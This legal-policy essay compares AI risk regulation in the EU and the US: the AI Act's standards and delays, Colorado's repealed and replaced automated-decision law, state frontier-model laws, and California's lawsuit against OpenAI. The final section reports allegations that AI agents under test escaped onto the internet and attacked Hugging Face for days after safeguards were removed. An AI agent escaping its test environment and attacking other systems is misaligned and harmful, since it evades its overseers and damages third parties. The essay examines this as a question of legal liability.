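Treating AI as a product has advantages. The product safety system already exists, companies know it, and regulators can pull a dangerous system off the market. But regulators can only recall a system after somebody notices the fault. A falling lift is obvious, but a hiring tool that unfairly marks people down can appear to work normally.

### The soft inside of the exoskeleton

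Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton" because it imposes binding duties and large fines but defines many of those duties vaguely. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative" and accuracy must be "appropriate". CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, write the technical standards that supply the details. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to have complied with the law, so most companies will probably treat the standard as the law.

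European standards bodies are more public than their American counterparts. The Commission requests the standards and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, checks their substance before giving them legal effect. It can write its own specifications if a standard deals poorly with fundamental rights. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that such standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. But Kaminski and Selbst doubt that the Commission will push hard for rights, and the Schrems cases give them some reason for doubt.

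The standards are late. The original deadline was April 2025, and a timeline published by the Council of the European Union shows it moving to August 2026. CEN-CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that, to save time, a standard could skip its final vote if the consultation on the draft went well. Comments from that consultation would then be addressed in the next version. The organisations called this exceptional and temporary, but it means that even a sound objection from a civil rights group could come too late to change the version that companies first use.

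The quality management standard, which concerns how a company organises its compliance work, took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A cybersecurity standard went out for consultation in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as its publication date.

The draft on risk, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is the most revealing document. It went out for consultation in May. It covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. It requires each provider to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An annex discusses how to set these criteria for rights, but only as guidance.

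Kaminski feared that private standards bodies would settle contested values out of public view. The Act leaves these questions to the standard, but under this draft the standards bodies would mostly leave them to the vendor. In the hiring example, the vendor would set the one-in-10,000 figure itself and record it in a file that a regulator may ask for but an applicant has no right to see.

There is a case for this approach, because one limit for every kind of AI system would be arbitrary. But it only works if regulators read the files and are willing to say when a limit is wrong. A market surveillance authority will find it much easier to do this for a brake than for a hiring tool.

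### Delay and deregulation

Kaminski and Selbst end by warning that weak standards, weak enforcement or amendment could gut the Act, given the pressure to deregulate from inside Europe and from the United States.

The Digital Omnibus bears out part of this. The main duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit were due on 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products move to 2 August 2028. The European Union cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. The hard shell of binding duties had to wait for the soft standards inside it, a problem the exoskeleton image would lead one to expect.

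The delay covers the impact assessments in Article 27 and the retailer's duty to tell applicants about the tool. Article 86 is in another chapter and formally began to apply in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't apply until December 2027, so probably no one can use it before then.

Older systems get even more time. If a vendor lawfully sells even one copy of a hiring tool before December 2027, it can keep selling that model to private employers without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Most AI tools change often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives vendors a reason to put off a major redesign, including one that would make the tool fairer. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

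It would still be too strong to say that the amendments gutted the Act. They added the new bans, kept the register, and gave the AI Office power over AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, including the power to inspect offices and impose fines. The requirements for high-risk systems are mostly intact on paper. Whether the EU postpones them again will be a better test of the warning than the first delay.

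### The opposite complaint

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, supports risk regulation but argues that much of the Act departs from it. He says lawmakers set broad categories in advance with little evidence about how much harm each use does. They counted the risks of AI but not its benefits, and they added the Act on top of sector laws that already dealt with some of the same dangers. Ebers thinks guidelines and later amendments can correct most of this.

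The Omnibus moved in that direction. It exempts most AI in machinery from the Act's direct requirements, leaving it to machinery law, and lets the Commission lift duties that other product laws already cover.

Ebers and Kaminski agree on more than it seems. Ebers, Kaminski and Selbst all think the Act's list of bans owes a lot to news stories. Ebers and Kaminski disagree mainly about weighing harms against benefits. Suppose a hiring tool discriminates against 200 people where human recruiters would have discriminated against 2,000. Under Ebers's approach, the reduction is a large benefit, and a law that ignores it may keep a worse system in place. Kaminski could accept the arithmetic and still object that the 200 people have no way to challenge what happened to them, and more data on the tool would not settle that objection.

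Other parts of the dispute can be tested. If Ebers is right, many systems on the high-risk list will turn out to cause little harm and cost a lot to certify, while serious incidents will come from systems that aren't on it. If Kaminski is right, courts and equality bodies will find unlawful discrimination by tools that carry the CE mark and comply with every standard. If the data protection authorities in Luxembourg and Malta find violations in the same tools that product regulators elsewhere have passed, that would also be good evidence that treating AI as a product hides such violations. Little of this evidence can exist before the high-risk duties start in December 2027.

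## How the critique applies to American AI law

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's. Kaminski's American evidence was two bills that did not become law and a voluntary framework. Colorado has since provided a better test of her critique. In 2024 its legislature passed a law built around companies' risk assessments, and in 2026, before that law took effect, the legislature replaced it with one built around individual rights.

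### Two bills and a voluntary framework

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in February 2022. It would have covered large companies that use software in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. They would have had to look for any "likely material negative impact" on consumers, try to reduce it, and keep testing the software.

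Companies would have kept the full assessments, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, would have published a yearly report and a database containing parts of them. Kaminski considers this a creative compromise, because engineers could write frankly in the full file and outsiders could still see some of it. But a retailer could have started using a hiring tool without asking the FTC first, and would largely have decided for itself what counted as a negative impact. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. Its supporters reintroduced it in 2023 and 2025, and Congress has passed neither version.

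Washington State's SB 5116, introduced in 2021, was much stricter but applied only to public agencies. It would have banned them from using systems that discriminate and from letting software alone make final decisions about residents' legal rights. For other systems, an agency would have needed to publish a draft assessment, take public comments and get approval from the state's chief information officer. The officer would also have written rules defining "systematic discrimination", with public involvement, so residents could have openly debated a choice that most AI laws leave to companies or standards bodies. Of the five instruments Kaminski compared, this came closest to a licence. The bill got a hearing in January 2022, but the legislature never passed it.

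NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, finished in January 2023, has lasted better. It describes four activities. An organisation *maps* what a system is for and whom it might affect, *measures* the risks, and *manages* them by using the system as it is, adding controls or withdrawing it. The fourth, *govern*, covers the company culture that makes the others work. NIST sets no limit on acceptable risk. In an early draft, it conceded that risks such as bias, unlike a model's accuracy, could not yet be measured automatically. Kaminski takes this as a sign that such risks fit poorly with this kind of regulation.

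State legislatures later gave the framework some legal force. Colorado's 2024 law offered a defence to companies that followed it and fixed their own violations, and a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 has a similar defence. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. Which harms belong in the framework is plainly a political question, even though it is written like an engineering manual.

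### Colorado's first law

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required companies that built or used high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A retailer that used an AI hiring tool would have had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment every year and after any major change, and tell applicants about the tool. A rejected applicant could have corrected wrong data and appealed the decision, with review by a person if technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

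Reasonable care is the usual test in American negligence cases, where a jury applies it to one accident at a time and later cases build on the results. Colorado's AI law used the same test, but only the attorney general could have sued, and a company that completed the required paperwork would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. The law therefore shared the main weakness Kaminski had described, although it also gave people rights that the Algorithmic Accountability Act lacked. Kaminski briefed Colorado's AI task force on definitions of AI on 16 September 2024.

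Lawmakers postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while they argued over changes. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court, which temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, had also confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer. On 14 May, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the law from 1 January 2027. On 8 June, Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) still reported that the old law would take effect in 22 days.

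### What Colorado dropped and what it kept

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* does not require reasonable care, a risk management programme or an impact assessment. A vendor must tell a retailer that uses its tool about the tool's known risks and limitations, but nobody has to look for unknown ones. A vendor therefore has less to disclose if it never tests whether its tool scores women lower.

The individual rights mostly remain. The retailer must tell applicants about the tool, but a prominent link is enough. If the retailer rejects someone, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can ask which tool and version the retailer used and what kinds of personal data went into it. The applicant can also correct factual errors, such as a wrong employment date, but not the score itself.

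An applicant can also ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and may not default to the tool's output. But the retailer only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Suppose the tool rejects 9,000 people, one in twenty asks for a review, and each review takes 20 minutes. That comes to 150 hours, or about a month of one employee's time, and the statute doesn't specify whether that is commercially reasonable.

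An applicant who never gets the explanation or the review can't sue, because the new law, like the old one, leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Until 2030, a company will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, on the assumption that the work would take two-fifths of one extra employee's time.

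People can still sue for discrimination under existing law, and here the new statute is stronger than Kaminski's critique might suggest. A court can hold both the vendor and the retailer liable and divide the fault between them. Their contract can't make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Following the new law also doesn't excuse breaking another, so compliance can't protect a company from a lawsuit the way FDA approval of its catheter protected Medtronic.

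The law requires much less in health care. Most of its provisions don't apply to hospitals and health insurers except when they hire people, though they have some duties when a tool decides who gets financial help. Otherwise, they need only give patients a general notice that they use "advanced technologies". The patients whom the 2019 health-care algorithm passed over would have received only that notice.

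### The dispute over the rules

The new law applies only if a tool "materially influences" a decision, and the attorney general has to write detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The October draft presumes material influence when the tool's output concerned the applicant, the person deciding looked at it, and the decision agreed with it. The retailer can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that a recruiter independently reviewed substantial information.

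In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Jordan Crenshaw (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce objects that this confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw argues that the rule "penalizes accuracy" because a careful recruiter who reads the résumé and happens to agree with the tool would trigger the presumption. The Chamber also wants at least twelve months to comply once the rules are final, and opposes making companies name each source of personal data or show applicants their final scores.

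EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified on 26 October that many of the draft rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

The attorney general has the better argument on the presumption. Without it, the state would have to prove that a score changed a recruiter's mind, and the retailer holds nearly all the evidence about that. The same problem of proof led scholars to prefer risk regulation to lawsuits. The draft already allows careful human review to count in a company's favour, as Crenshaw rightly says it should.

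### Whether Colorado supports the critique

Colorado replaced self-assessment with individual rights, which Kaminski's critique only partly supports. She wanted rights in addition to risk regulation, and Colorado removed most of its risk regulation.

The timing and content of the change both suggest industry pressure. The law firm Lathrop GPM notes that businesses had criticised the old law's risk management and impact assessment duties, which lawmakers then removed. According to *Colorado Act Legislation*, a summary by the law firm Taft, many in the technology industry had warned that companies would avoid doing business in the state. The summary also describes several years of negotiation with groups that wanted more regulation, so the result was a compromise, and the surviving rights are probably what those groups gained.

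No company ever had to complete an impact assessment under Colorado's law, so the repeal is evidence about politics, not about whether the assessments would have worked. It does count against Kaminski's forecast that lawmakers were very unlikely to throw out AI risk regulation entirely. The forecast still holds for the United States as a whole, but for automated decisions in Colorado it nearly proved wrong within three years.

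PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change more favorably, as a shift in the state's attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes. This is only half right. The new duties begin when a decision goes against someone, but discrimination often shows up only when many decisions are compared, and the new law doesn't require anyone to compare them.

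California is now closer to what Kaminski recommended. Its rules on automated decisions under the state privacy law also start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They require companies to assess risks and give people rights to information and, in some cases, to opt out. They cover fewer systems than Colorado's law because they apply only to tools that replace a human decision-maker or come close to doing so.

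### Laws for the largest models

States have also begun to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, issue a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act adds a yearly independent audit, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*).

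Kaminski's article predates these laws, so comparing them to its four models is a matter of interpretation. The laws are mostly compulsory enterprise risk management, since each company writes its own framework and decides how much risk to accept. The published documents borrow from the disclosure model, but nobody has to invite or answer comments. Limiting the duties to the biggest developers resembles the British practice of concentrating on the largest dangers. The laws involve very little quantitative assessment, although California defines a catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

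None of the three requires a licence. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, a measure Kaminski thinks AI laws underuse. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

The Illinois audit is the most direct answer to Kaminski's worry that nobody outside the company checks its work, provided the auditors are independent. Incident reports could also help, but California's definition of a critical incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so it may not cover a model breaking into another company's computers without physically hurting anyone.

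### Congress and the states

Two Senate bills from September 2025, neither of which has become law, contain the tools that Kaminski found missing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar companies from releasing the most advanced models unless they take part in a federal testing programme. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Hawley, would let people sue over harm from defective AI systems under federal product liability rules.

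The AI company Anthropic has circulated a lighter proposal, which Politico published in October 2026. Under that draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would have to show quickly that a model is dangerous, whereas the FDA requires a drug company to show that its product is safe. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part because the wording was imprecise.

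Other attempts to override state AI laws have gone further. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. When the proposal returned in that year's defence bill, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). It failed again. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's for criticism. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but federal pressure gave legislators another reason to back down, and Colorado repealed its law five months later.

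If Congress overrode state AI laws without replacing them with comparable duties, the weaknesses Kaminski describes would get worse. Companies would no longer have to do even light self-assessments, and depending on the law's wording, some lawsuits might be barred too.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. California sued on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during testing and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It adds that, by OpenAI's account, the company found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. No court has yet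 ruled on these claims.

The case bears on whether lawsuits can supply what risk regulation lacks. The first obstacle, a familiar one, is that developers may not have foreseen the harm. California argues that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and sometimes destructively, and that this made an attack "entirely foreseeable". An attack can be foreseeable even if the model is unpredictable, because a company can expect a dangerous model to cause trouble without knowing what kind. If a court agrees, later plaintiffs could use the same reasoning.

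A lawsuit can also uncover facts. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. A judge can now order the company to produce more. Regulators would then learn something about testing practices that no published safety framework is likely to reveal, unless the parties settle first, as Uber and Herzberg's family did.

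The suit is much weaker as compensation. California sued on behalf of its people under unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It wants penalties, court orders and "abatement", meaning that OpenAI would have to remove the danger. Abatement can be expensive. In an earlier California nuisance case, three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million towards cleaning up lead paint, but that took 19 years. None of this would repay Hugging Face for its losses, and it would have to bring its own case to recover them.

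Kaminski uses the term civil recourse for lawsuits in which injured people or their families can seek money for their own losses and decide whether to accept a settlement. In November 2025, for example, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI on behalf of teenagers and adults harmed by chatbots, with claims that include wrongful death, as MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports. A state can sometimes seek damages too, as Florida did in a June 2026 suit against OpenAI that includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026). But the state's lawyers control that case, and they may care more about changing the company's conduct than about any one family.

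Unlike a private plaintiff, a state can investigate before any victim comes forward. California had an obvious place to start because Hugging Face noticed the attack, but rejected job applicants seldom notice that anything is wrong. Colorado's attorney general could investigate the maker of a hiring tool in the same way, but would first need a reason to suspect the company. The state has just repealed the assessments that might have provided one.
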